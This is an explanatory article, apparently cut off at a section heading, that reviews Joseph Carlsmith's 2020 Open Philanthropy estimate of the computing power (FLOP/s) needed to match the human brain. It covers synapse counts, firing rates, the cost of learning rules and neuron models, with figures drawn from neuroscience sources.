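# The 2020 Open Philanthropy review of the computing power needed to match the human brain

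## What the review asked and what it answered

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have long used the human brain as a benchmark. The brain performs every task a human mind can, so counting the events inside it gives some evidence about how powerful a computer must be to do the same. In September 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, published a long review of that evidence by Joseph Carlsmith.

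Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does, given the right software, which "may be very hard to create". FLOP/s counts the arithmetic steps a computer takes each second, so 10^15 FLOP/s is a million billion steps a second. He thought it unlikely, with a probability below 10%, that more than 10^21 FLOP/s are needed, which is a million times as many. These probabilities express his personal confidence and can't be measured directly. Carlsmith added that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

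Hardware of roughly this power already existed. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary of the same work, gives two examples. The V100, a graphics processor then widely used by AI developers, ran at up to about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. The Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and cost around $1 billion. On paper, ten V100s costing $100,000 would have reached 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith warned against reading this as a forecast that brain-level AI was near, because a computer powerful enough to run such a system is of little use until someone creates the system.

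### Who wrote it, and for whom

Carlsmith's academic background is in philosophy, so he consulted more than 30 experts to make up for what he lacked in neuroscience, computer science and physics. Most were neuroscientists, and he published notes of the conversations with their approval. He gave weight to their hunches and to factual claims he had not checked, and he drew on unpublished papers that seemed credible. He acknowledged that he had spoken to people who were willing to talk, were recommended by other experts, or had some connection to his professional circle, and he suspected that this biased the group towards lower estimates. His suspicion deserves some weight, because his own conclusion is also towards the low end and he often cites the sympathy of "various experts" in its support.

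The project began with arguments from Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had suggested ways to estimate the brain's computing needs from its signalling and from the performance of artificial vision systems, and the review uses his names for two of its four methods. The project grew well beyond those arguments, and Carlsmith asked readers not to attribute his conclusions to Amodei.

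Open Philanthropy wanted the answer because it was making grants to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and the right grants depend in part on when such AI might arrive. Two earlier forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had approached that question by estimating when available computer hardware would match the brain. Both knew that a machine also needs software and offered further arguments about it. Carlsmith's figure was instead meant as one input to his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecast, the biological anchors model, which covers the computation needed to train an AI system as well as to run one.

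### FLOP/s as the unit

A floating point number is written in the computer's version of scientific notation, as a string of digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. The number of FLOPs measures the size of a calculation, while FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a machine performs per second.

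A powerful computer needs more than fast arithmetic. It must also hold the information it needs and move it to the right place in time, or its arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith noted that arithmetic is often not the tightest constraint in brain modelling. For instance, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of all the connections in his large brain simulation. He did not have that much, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

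Carlsmith chose FLOP/s anyway, mainly because Cotra's forecast needed figures in that unit. For every number in the review, he made the idealising assumption that the computer has as much memory, bandwidth and other resources as it needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. He excluded absurdly large amounts, such as enough memory for the computer to look up every answer in a table instead of calculating it. The assumption isolates one quantity, but it also means that matching a FLOP/s figure from the review doesn't show that a machine could do a brain's work.

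The review measures computing power in FLOPs, but it assumes only that a computer performing enough of them could produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs. The brain itself need not perform FLOPs. It has no central clock, it runs an enormous number of processes in parallel, and much of what it does may look nothing like arithmetic.

### The parts of the brain that the estimate counts

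A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. It typically receives signals from other neurons through branching extensions called dendrites, and a long, thin projection called the axon carries signals away from the cell body. The axon splits into branches at its far end, and each branch meets another cell at a junction called a synapse, where a narrow gap separates the two cells.

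The signal is electrical within a neuron and chemical at the gap between neurons. Pumps in the neuron's outer membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles (ions) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it lets calcium into the axon's endings. The calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across the gap and attach to receptors on the receiving neuron. The receptors cause ion channels to open, which moves the receiving neuron's membrane potential a little closer to its threshold or a little further away.

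Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size and direction of a synapse's effect on the receiving neuron in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, a process called synaptic plasticity. A neuron can also change how it responds to its inputs in general (intrinsic plasticity), and over longer periods synapses and whole neurons grow and die. The brain presumably stores much of what it learns in these changes.

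Carlsmith called the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and it is the event on which the largest part of his estimate rests. How many such events there are depends first on how many synapses there are. The best count he found put the adult male brain at about 86 billion neurons, give or take 8 billion, which he rounded to 10^11. An average neuron has somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the total comes to

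10^11 neurons × (10^3 to 10^4) synapses per neuron = 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

Of the two figures, the synapse count is much less certain, because synapses are only a few hundred nanometres across, can be seen only with an electron microscope, and start to decay shortly after death. The count alone makes the final answer uncertain by a factor of ten, apart from any uncertainty about what a synapse does.

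This textbook account of the parts is fairly settled, but Carlsmith judged knowledge of how they process information together to be extremely limited. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when he wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. A shortage of data explains some of this, but perhaps not all. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied analogues of their field's standard techniques to a simulation of the 6502, an old microprocessor. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, and Jonas and Kording could observe and manipulate every part of the simulation. The techniques revealed interesting structure but not how the chip processes information.

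Such results made Carlsmith pessimistic about how robust any estimate could be. He went ahead because he wanted to make a sensible bet now about where the science will end up, rather than report an established finding. A grant-maker that has to plan around some date for advanced AI makes such a bet implicitly whatever it does, while a neuroscientist deciding what to study next may reasonably decline to make one.

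### A budget that is big enough

Earlier estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, partly because they answer different questions. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a summary page by a research group that studies the future of AI, lists figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The group had not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015 and considered some of the figures not credible on their face. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to reproduce a brain's workings in software at several levels of detail. They gave 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' detailed electrical behaviour and 10^25 for their chemistry as well. K. Eric Drexler instead compared AI programs with the brain on narrow tasks, and concluded that fewer than 10^15 FLOP/s cover the brain's basic functional capacity. Their figures do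 not contradict his, since a program that translates as well as a person need not imitate the chemistry of a person's neurons.

Carlsmith asked how far the brain provides evidence that a computer with a given number of FLOP/s could perform any task a human brain can perform. Like Drexler's, this question is about performance. Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relationship between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, reading a random paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing a review as good as an average referee's within a week, and getting a perfect score in six hours on a new set of problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates.

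F has to be large enough to cover what a typical brain can do, not what a "superbrain" that matches the best human at everything at once could do. The number of neurons varies between brains by something like 10 to 50%, but that difference is too small to matter in an estimate rounded to the nearest factor of ten. Carlsmith calls a program that performs tasks as well as a typical human brain a task-functional model, and most of the review concerns how much computing power it would take to run one.

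He used an analogy to explain what kind of answer he wanted. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so you study it. If it is made of brick, you count the bricks. If it is made of steel, you try to work out how many bricks could replace a given amount of steel. If all goes well, you learn that, say, 100,000 bricks are enough. That may not be the minimum, because a better design might need far fewer.

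The brain is the old bridge, and it is probably a steel one. A successful estimate from the brain shows that some budget is sufficient and leaves open how far below it the true minimum lies. The two halves of the headline answer are easier to interpret with this in mind. Let M be the smallest number of FLOP/s with which some possible program could perform any task that the brain can. The answer then amounts to:

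- P(M ≤ 10^15) > 50%
- P(M ≤ 10^21) > 90%

Both statements, including the one worded as "unlikely that more than 10^21 is required", are claims that a given amount of computing power is probably enough. Neither sets a lower bound on M. Someone could therefore think that a faithful model of the brain's neurons needs 10^17 FLOP/s and still accept the first statement, because they think more efficient software would do the same work with a hundredth of the computing power.

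Carlsmith did not investigate how much more efficient than the brain software could be, which is a hard question in its own right. Paul Christiano, another technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, expected the possible improvement to be small in at least some cases. He thought the brain performs some tasks in close to the most efficient way possible, and that those tasks take up most of its resources. If he is right, the computing power the brain uses for those tasks is near the minimum they require, and evidence about the brain bears on M far more directly. Carlsmith reported this view without investigating it.

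The bridge example also shows why Carlsmith avoided talk of the number of FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. The number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge depends on whether the bricks need to carry the same load, copy the same shape, or do something else. He found no reading of "equivalent" for the brain that he considered satisfactory, though in an appendix he attached probabilities to one particular kind of brain model, with a median of around 10^15 FLOP/s.

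### What the question leaves out

The review's largest omission is an estimate of how hard the software would be to find. Saying that a program running on 10^15 FLOP/s could match the brain means only that such a program is possible. Carlsmith gives the example of superintelligent aliens who could match the brain using only the computers we have. That they could do so is very little indication of when humans will.

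In machine learning, developers train a system by running it repeatedly and adjusting it until it performs well, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself to master the game. A laboratory might own hardware that could run a brain-level system and still fall far short of the computing power or data needed to train one.

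Carlsmith also limited the review to tasks that turn inputs into outputs. The FLOP/s figure has no bearing on whether a system that matched human performance would be conscious, matter morally, or count as the continuation of a particular person. Many tasks also need a body, and for those he counted only the brain's share of the work.

Carlsmith assumed that sufficiently powerful ordinary computers (not quantum ones) can in principle perform all these tasks. He noted that the assumption is widely shared among scientists, but did not defend it against critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose.

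### The four methods

No instrument reads off a brain's FLOP/s, so every figure in the review comes from an indirect route. Carlsmith used four:

- The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's biological mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales the cost up to the whole brain.
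- The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, about 20 watts, and uses the minimum energy that physics demands for erasing a bit of information to argue for an upper bound.
- The communication method infers how much the brain computes from how much information it moves around.

The review gives the mechanistic method the most space and relies on it most in its conclusion, while discussing the communication method only briefly. All four methods are limited by how little is known about how the brain processes information, but at different points. The mechanistic method requires deciding which biological details matter for performance, and the functional method requires an estimate of what share of the brain's work a given region does. The limit method doesn't depend on most of the biological details, but getting from erased bits to FLOP/s requires a further argument.

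## Counting signals at synapses, and the cost of learning

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behaviour of every molecule in the brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s, so the result of the mechanistic method depends almost entirely on what the model leaves out. Carlsmith counted only what changes the signals a cell sends to other cells, a rule he first heard from Amodei. A neuron contributes to tasks such as reading a sentence or catching a ball through these signals, so a chemical process inside it that doesn't affect them doesn't affect the task. A model that turns the same inputs into the same outgoing signals can therefore replace the neuron.

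The rule limits what the model must reproduce, but reproducing it could still take a lot of computation. A very complicated process inside the cell may determine its signals, and the model would then have to match the result of that process somehow.

Carlsmith split the signals into three groups and added up their costs:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard neuron signalling covers the effect of each spike on the neuron that receives it (synaptic transmission) and whether that neuron then fires. Learning covers how experience changes both. Other signalling covers everything else, such as chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, and Carlsmith expected it to add little. He estimated the computing power needed for both synaptic transmission and learning by counting the spikes that arrive at synapses.

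### The synaptic budget

The calculation for synaptic transmission multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes arriving at each synapse per second × FLOP per spike through synapse

Carlsmith's low and high values give:

- Low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

The two results differ by a factor of 10,000. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of 10, and the computation needed to handle one spike contributes the remaining factor of 100. The synapse count and firing rate alone give a range of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

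### The number of synapses

Carlsmith's range for synapses is based on a textbook average per neuron. It can be checked against synapse density, which more recent electron microscopy has measured. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* reports 1,345 synapses in 2,585 cubic micrometres of the outermost layer of the human entorhinal cortex, or about 0.5 per cubic micrometre. The density did not differ between layers. A large computer model, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, assumes a slightly higher density of 0.66 throughout the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

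If the cortex has a volume of roughly 500 cubic centimetres, it would hold between 2.5 and 3.3 × 10^14 synapses at those densities. This is close to AI Impacts' estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, and near the middle of Carlsmith's range on a logarithmic scale. The true total for the brain must be somewhat higher, because the entorhinal count left out synapses on or near cell bodies and the calculation covers only the cortex.

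Some neurons have far more synapses than the textbook average. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* describes a model neuron with about 26,000 excitatory synapses. It also warns that some older counts may be too low by a factor of about three, because they relied on spines, the small protrusions where many synapses sit, and a microscope image shows only the spines at a dendrite's sides. But the modellers chose the higher density partly because the model neuron would not otherwise fire at a reasonable rate, so the figure of 26,000 is not purely a measurement.

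Even if every neuron in the human cortex had 26,000 synapses, the total would stay within Carlsmith's range. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion neurons for the cortex, so the total would be 3 to 4 × 10^14 synapses.

There may also be an error in the other direction. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron because each synapse belongs to two neurons. This is correct only if the figure per neuron includes outgoing as well as incoming connections. Halving changes the answer by a factor of two, which is small compared with the factor of ten that Carlsmith already allowed.

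### How often a spike arrives

Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but on average they fire much less often. Recordings from living animals usually give averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second (Hz), and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10 Hz. He chose 0.1 to 1 Hz, mainly because of an argument about energy.

After each spike, a neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that one spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, and that the cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 of these molecules a minute. If all of that energy went to spikes, the cortex could produce about 2.4 × 10^10 of them a second, or 1.5 to 2 a second for each of its 12 to 16 billion neurons. Lennie attributed only 13% of the energy to spiking and another 13% to reversing the ion flows that spikes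 cause. Counting only those shares lowers the rate to between 0.2 and 0.5 spikes a second per neuron.

Lennie calculated an average firing rate of 0.16 Hz. When he used values that all tended to understate the energy a spike uses, the average rose to only 0.94 Hz. He calculated that a rate of 1.8 Hz would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses.

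Recordings give higher rates partly because an electrode detects a neuron only when it fires, so active cells are over-represented. Shoham and colleagues suggested in 2005 that experimenters may be missing large numbers of nearly silent neurons. By one estimate, such neurons make up more than 90% of those in the part of a cat's cortex that first receives visual signals.

The energy argument is strong for the cortex, but the formula applies its result to the whole brain. The cortex contains only 15 to 25% of a mammal's brain neurons, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Cells elsewhere may fire more often, and Shoham and colleagues named the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum as an active type. The formula also assumes that neurons that fire often have no more outgoing synapses than those that fire rarely. If they have more,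 the average synapse receives more spikes than the average neuron fires.

An average firing rate of 10 Hz would raise the high end of the synaptic budget from 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, but it would mean Lennie's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100. Carlsmith thought this possible but unlikely, and he doubted the 100 Hz that several earlier estimates had used. Bostrom, for example, assumed 100 Hz in 1998 and got about 10^17 operations a second. The same calculation at 1 Hz gives about 10^15.

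The brain's limited energy supply may also rule out combining the highest synapse count with the highest firing rate, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses presumably uses more energy per spike than one with 1,000. If so, 10^15 spikes through synapses per second is already a generous upper estimate.

### What one spike costs to model

In Carlsmith's simplest model of a synapse, an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight *w* to the receiving neuron's membrane potential *V*, which takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that, setting learning aside, most people in the field assume that a single weight captures a spike's immediate effect.

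Artificial neural networks appear to need two operations per input, because they multiply each input by a weight before adding it. A single spike needs no multiplication, because it either arrives or doesn't, so the weight is either added or not. An input to an artificial network is more like a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey, so two operations per input come to fewer than two per spike.

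The addition doesn't have to be very precise, either. Computers usually store a floating point number in 32 bits, or in 16 for what engineers call half precision. Published estimates for the brain are much lower:

- The neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested 6 to 7 bits for quantities such as the membrane potential.
- Bartol and colleagues (2015) put the information at each synapse at 4.7 bits or more, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths.
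- Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) wrote that some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths.

Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits of precision would be enough, so his FLOP is a less precise operation than the standard one. Comparisons with a computer's advertised speed should account for the precision at which the maker measured it.

#### Random release

Real synapses are unreliable. Each one stores neurotransmitter in small sacs called vesicles, and an arriving spike releases a given vesicle only with some probability. The chance that a spike releases anything ranges from below 10% at some synapses to above 90% at others. A model that reproduced this randomness would have to draw a random number for each spike.

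In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano estimates that the random draw for a synapse with ten vesicles, at 8 bits of precision, would take about as much energy as one FLOP. Including random release would then roughly double the compute needed for the one-addition model, which is a small change in a range that extends to 100. Most neural network models leave the randomness out, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates it in more complex ways.

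Some human synapses may also be more reliable than the general picture suggests. The review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* describes synapses in the deep layers of the human cortex with large release sites and many vesicles ready for release, a structure it calls "consistent with high reliability". Structure is only indirect evidence of how a synapse behaves, but this evidence gives no reason to raise the budget.

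#### Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP

A spike's effect on the receiving neuron also takes time. Ion channels at the synapse open and then close over some milliseconds, so the synapse's conductance (how easily ions can pass) rises and falls. The one-addition model replaces this gradual change with an instantaneous jump.

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar included the curve in a 2010 estimate that he intended as a lower bound. He allowed 40 FLOP for each synapse's response over 20 milliseconds, at least 1 for multiplying by the weight and at least 10 for learning, which makes roughly 50 FLOP per spike. With 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and an average rate of 5 Hz, the total is:

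2.4 × 10^14 × 5 × 50 = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

With Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 Hz, Sarpeshkar's calculation would have given 1.2 × 10^15 to 1.2 × 10^16. His "lower bound" is therefore no more certain than his firing rate, which is about 30 times Lennie's.

Carlsmith wasn't sure how Sarpeshkar had arrived at the 40 FLOP. Neither was Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind who also advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* record his view that the curve matters, because a model without it would miscalculate the combined effect of spikes that arrive close together. He still expected that a model could simplify the curve or leave it out.

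His view has a mathematical justification in the simplest case. If many synapses on a neuron produce curves of the same shape, and their effects simply add up, a program can sum the weights of the arriving spikes and apply the curve once to the sum. It then computes the curve for each neuron rather than for each spike at each synapse. The shortcut fails where inputs interact in more complicated ways, as they do in some dendrites.

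#### How complicated a synapse could be

Marblestone thought 1 FLOP might well be too few for other reasons. A synapse might adjust its response to each spike according to its recent activity, the chemicals around it, the concentrations of different ions, and the time since the receiving neuron last fired. He imagined the synapse as a small machine with dozens of possible states. But he would have found thousands of FLOP per spike "very strange", partly because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms to compute with, each of them noisy.

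His best guess was 10 to 100 FLOP per spike, with a low estimate of 1 and a high estimate of about 100. Multiplying the best guess by Carlsmith's count of spikes gives 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOPs matches Marblestone's low and high estimates, but the match is weak confirmation because Marblestone read a draft of the review and both men chose their upper figure with Sarpeshkar's estimate in mind. Carlsmith says he started from 1 FLOP and that 10 to 100 times as much would cover the complications he knew about. The upper figure is a safety margin and was not derived from measurements of what synapses do.

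### Counting spikes or counting milliseconds

All of these figures assume that a synapse costs nothing while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations work differently. They advance in small steps of time, often a millisecond, and update every synapse at every step. The number of updates is then:

(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × 1,000 steps a second = 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second

This count doesn't yet include the FLOP needed for each update. If each update takes 1 FLOP, the low end is 10^17 FLOP/s, which equals the top of Carlsmith's range for synapses. If each takes 100 FLOP, the range becomes 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP/s. No other choice in the synaptic calculation changes the result as much.

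Sandberg and Bostrom estimated by time-steps, which is one reason their figures are so much higher than Carlsmith's. He even thought their 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons was too low by their own method. Elsewhere they multiplied the number of parts by the FLOP per part in each step and the number of steps per second, and 10^15 parts, 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps give 10^19 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith counted spikes because, in the one-addition model, a synapse contributes nothing when no spike arrives, and adding zero a thousand times a second doesn't make the model more accurate. Simulations can skip these additions in practice. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), for example, built a large simulation of the cortex that updated its neurons at every time-step but its synapses only when a spike arrived. Ordinary AI hardware does multiply by zero, and some newer chips are designed to avoid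 this. Carlsmith saw it as an engineering problem rather than a fact about what the brain's tasks require.

The argument is weaker if a program has to track changes inside the synapse between spikes. If a quantity only fades with time, the program can calculate in one step, at the next spike, how far it has faded. But when several quantities continually affect one another, there may be no such shortcut, and the program would have to keep updating them between spikes. This is most likely to happen with the processes involved in learning.

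### What learning adds

An estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain on every task it can perform has to include learning, because learning a new skill is one of those tasks. A model of the adult brain might manage with fixed synaptic weights for a task like tying shoes, which requires very little learning.

Some of the changes involved in learning are so rare that modelling them would take very little computation. In adult mice, 3 to 5% of dendritic spines disappear over two weeks, and a similar share form. If 5% of 10^15 human synapses changed at that speed, that would be about 4 × 10^7 changes a second. Even at 100,000 FLOP per change, modelling them would take 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is less than the lowest figure for synaptic transmission. De Schutter pointed out that networks of neurons can rewire themselves within tens of minutes, but this calculation leaves a lot of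 room for faster change.

Changes in the strength of existing synapses are harder to dismiss. Some last only hundreds of milliseconds, and at least one form of learning depends on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes. Slow changes can also require frequent calculation. Marblestone gave the example of a synapse that sets a temporary marker whenever a spike arrives, but changes its strength only after a later chemical signal. The strength might change rarely, but a model would still have to update the marker at every spike.

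Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith compared how much computation several proposed models of learning would require. He took the figures mainly from experts' comments and did not investigate the models in depth.

| Learning rule | How it works | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | A synapse changes according to activity on both sides of it, sometimes together with a reward signal | 3 to 5 FLOP per update |
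| Benna and Fusi's synapse | Each synapse contains several linked variables that change at different speeds | 2 to 30 times a model with one variable per synapse |
| Gradient descent | The network measures how each weight affected its error and adjusts the weight to reduce it | About twice a network that doesn't learn |
| Second-order gradient descent | The adjustment also takes account of how the slope of the error changes | Very large, and rises steeply with the size of the network |
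| Node perturbation | The network makes random changes and keeps those that bring a reward | Less than twice a network that doesn't learn |

One version of a Hebbian learning rule multiplies a learning rate, the activity of the sending neuron, the activity of the receiving neuron and a reward signal, then adds the result to the synapse's weight. Each update takes three multiplications and one addition, or 4 FLOP. If the rule also updates a synapse when the receiving neuron fires, the number of updates roughly doubles. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador expected the general outline of Hebbian rules to be correct, and Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, uses a version of such a rule in his models.

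Gradient descent is the standard way to train artificial networks. After a network produces an answer, a second calculation runs backwards through it to work out the adjustments, which takes about as much computation as producing the answer. Researchers disagree about whether neurons do anything similar. Three of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, nevertheless favoured estimates in this range. Richards also thought it reasonable to allow ten times as much computation for learning as for synaptic transmission. Marblestone expected the computation for both Hebbian-type rules and methods like gradient descent to stay within a factor of 10 to 100 of the one-addition model.

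Node perturbation and second-order methods, the rules in the table that need the least and the most computation, both look unlikely. Richards thought that people learn from less data than node perturbation would need. According to Open Philanthropy's notes of the conversations, Christiano considered it "extremely implausible" that the brain uses a second-order method, and Marblestone had never seen a proposal for how it could.

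Benna and Fusi's 2016 model is the best argument that a synapse needs more computation, because it solves a known problem. A synapse that changes easily soon overwrites old memories, while one that resists change can't learn new things. The model gives each synapse several linked variables, so that the fast ones can respond to new experience while the slow ones preserve what came before. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) gave artificial learning systems synapses of this kind, with 30 extra variables each, and found that the systems forgot less of what they had learned. The programs took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

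Running time is a poor guide to FLOP, however, since a program spends time on many other things. The arithmetic in this model grows in proportion to the number of variables, so a factor of 30 is the safer figure. Because the variables are linked, a program might also have to follow each synapse between spikes. Updating 30 variables at each synapse every millisecond, at 1 FLOP each, would take 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The slow variables surely don't need updating that often, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on counting updates per spike rather than per millisecond.

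Carlsmith also looked at how the brain uses energy. Lennie's figures assign 54% of the cortex's energy use to standard neuron signalling, including the energy needed to keep neurons ready to fire. Learning accounts for only part of the remaining 46%. If computation is proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total. Carlsmith acknowledged that this is a big assumption, because a process that uses very little energy can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

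His best guess was that learning takes no more computation than synaptic transmission, at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, and possibly less than 1. Adding learning therefore at most doubles the estimate for synapses, and the doubling disappears when he rounds to the nearest factor of ten. The range fits most proposals in the table, though a factor of 30 fits only if the model it multiplies needs no more than about 3 FLOP per spike.

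Kording's alternative was that the brain might learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. If so, the range would not hold, because there are considerably more ion channels than synapses, and the number of spikes arriving at synapses would be the wrong starting point for estimating the computing power needed for learning. Kording also said that current techniques are very bad at measuring how ion channels change, and that neuroscientists tend to avoid studying these changes for that reason. The lack of evidence for his idea therefore counts only slightly against it.

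Carlsmith responded to possibilities of this kind by arguing that failing to rule something out doesn't make it the best guess. That is a good reason to keep the central estimate, but a weaker reason to be confident in the upper end, and he listed learning among the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method.

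## Modelling how a neuron decides to fire

The synaptic budget covers the effect of each arriving spike on the receiving neuron. A model must also compute whether those effects make the neuron fire. Carlsmith called this step a firing decision and gave it a separate budget of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synaptic transmission.

Firing decisions could need as much computation as synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. Barak Pearlmutter expected the computation for firing decisions to be "in the noise". But the synaptic budget counts computation only when a spike arrives, while many simulations recalculate every neuron's membrane potential each millisecond to check whether it has reached the threshold. For 10^11 neurons, that is 10^14 updates a second, in the middle of the synaptic budget's range of 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes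 a second. Whether neurons or synapses need more computation therefore depends on how complicated each update is, and on whether a model needs a thousand updates per neuron each second.

### Four neuron models and what they cost

Neuroscientists' models of neurons range from a line of arithmetic to reconstructions of a cell's shape and electrical properties. To scale a model up to the whole brain, Carlsmith multiplied its FLOP per time-step by the number of time-steps per second and by 10^11 neurons.

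| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit (ReLU) | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating one cortical neuron | about 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | about 2 × 10^21 |

A ReLU, a standard unit of modern artificial networks, outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The additions count as synaptic computation, so the firing decision is only the comparison with zero, which Paul Christiano estimated at less than 1 FLOP.

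Integrate-and-fire models are a little closer to biology. Inputs build up in the membrane potential, and the model produces a spike when the potential reaches a threshold. Eugene Izhikevich calculated that such models take 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, but he noted that simple versions can't reproduce some common behaviour, such as firing fast when a stimulus begins and then slowing down. His own model can reproduce this behaviour with two equations and one nonlinear term, and it takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. Carlsmith considered it a decent default because it reproduces more behaviour with about the same amount of computation.

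The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to track the flow of different ions through the membrane. It takes about 90 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model. Izhikevich claimed that his equations differ from a class of detailed Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. If he is right, the extra computation adds biological detail that a task-functional model doesn't need. The version in the table treats the neuron as one compartment with the same voltage everywhere, so it models ions in detail but ignores the cell's shape.

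Carlsmith took the FLOP counts for the Izhikevich and Hodgkin-Huxley models from Izhikevich and did not verify them. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told him that the computing power a Hodgkin-Huxley model actually needs depends heavily on the hardware, the programming language and the method of solving the equations. The detailed simulation that the deep network imitates might need more than any model in the table, at 10^24 FLOP/s for a whole brain. This is a very loose estimate based on how much faster the network ran than the simulation.

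### Whether a neuron needs an update every millisecond

Rahul Sarpeshkar appears to have used the Hodgkin-Huxley figure of 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, but to have counted it only once per spike. At the firing rates in the synaptic budget, that method gives:

10^11 neurons × (0.1 to 1) spikes per second × 1,200 FLOP = 1.2 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This is at least a thousand times less than the same model needs when it runs continuously. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano gives a reason why a similar approach could work. A program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate the times of all its spikes in that period at once. The brain's many loops complicate this, because a neuron's spikes can affect its own later inputs. But the signal takes time to travel around a loop, so the program can safely collect inputs for at least that long. How much computation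 this would save depends on whether the program can find the spike times faster than by stepping through the period.

There is also evidence for shorter time-steps. Hansel and colleagues reported in 1998 that large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with very small steps, at least with standard methods of solving the equations. Steps of 0.001 milliseconds would raise the computing power needed for Izhikevich's model to about 10^18 FLOP/s. Chris Eliasmith, however, typically uses 1-millisecond steps, and his simulations recognise numbers and predict number sequences. His results are more relevant to a question about performing tasks, although these tasks are far easier than most of what a brain does.

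### Why the review stopped at 10^17

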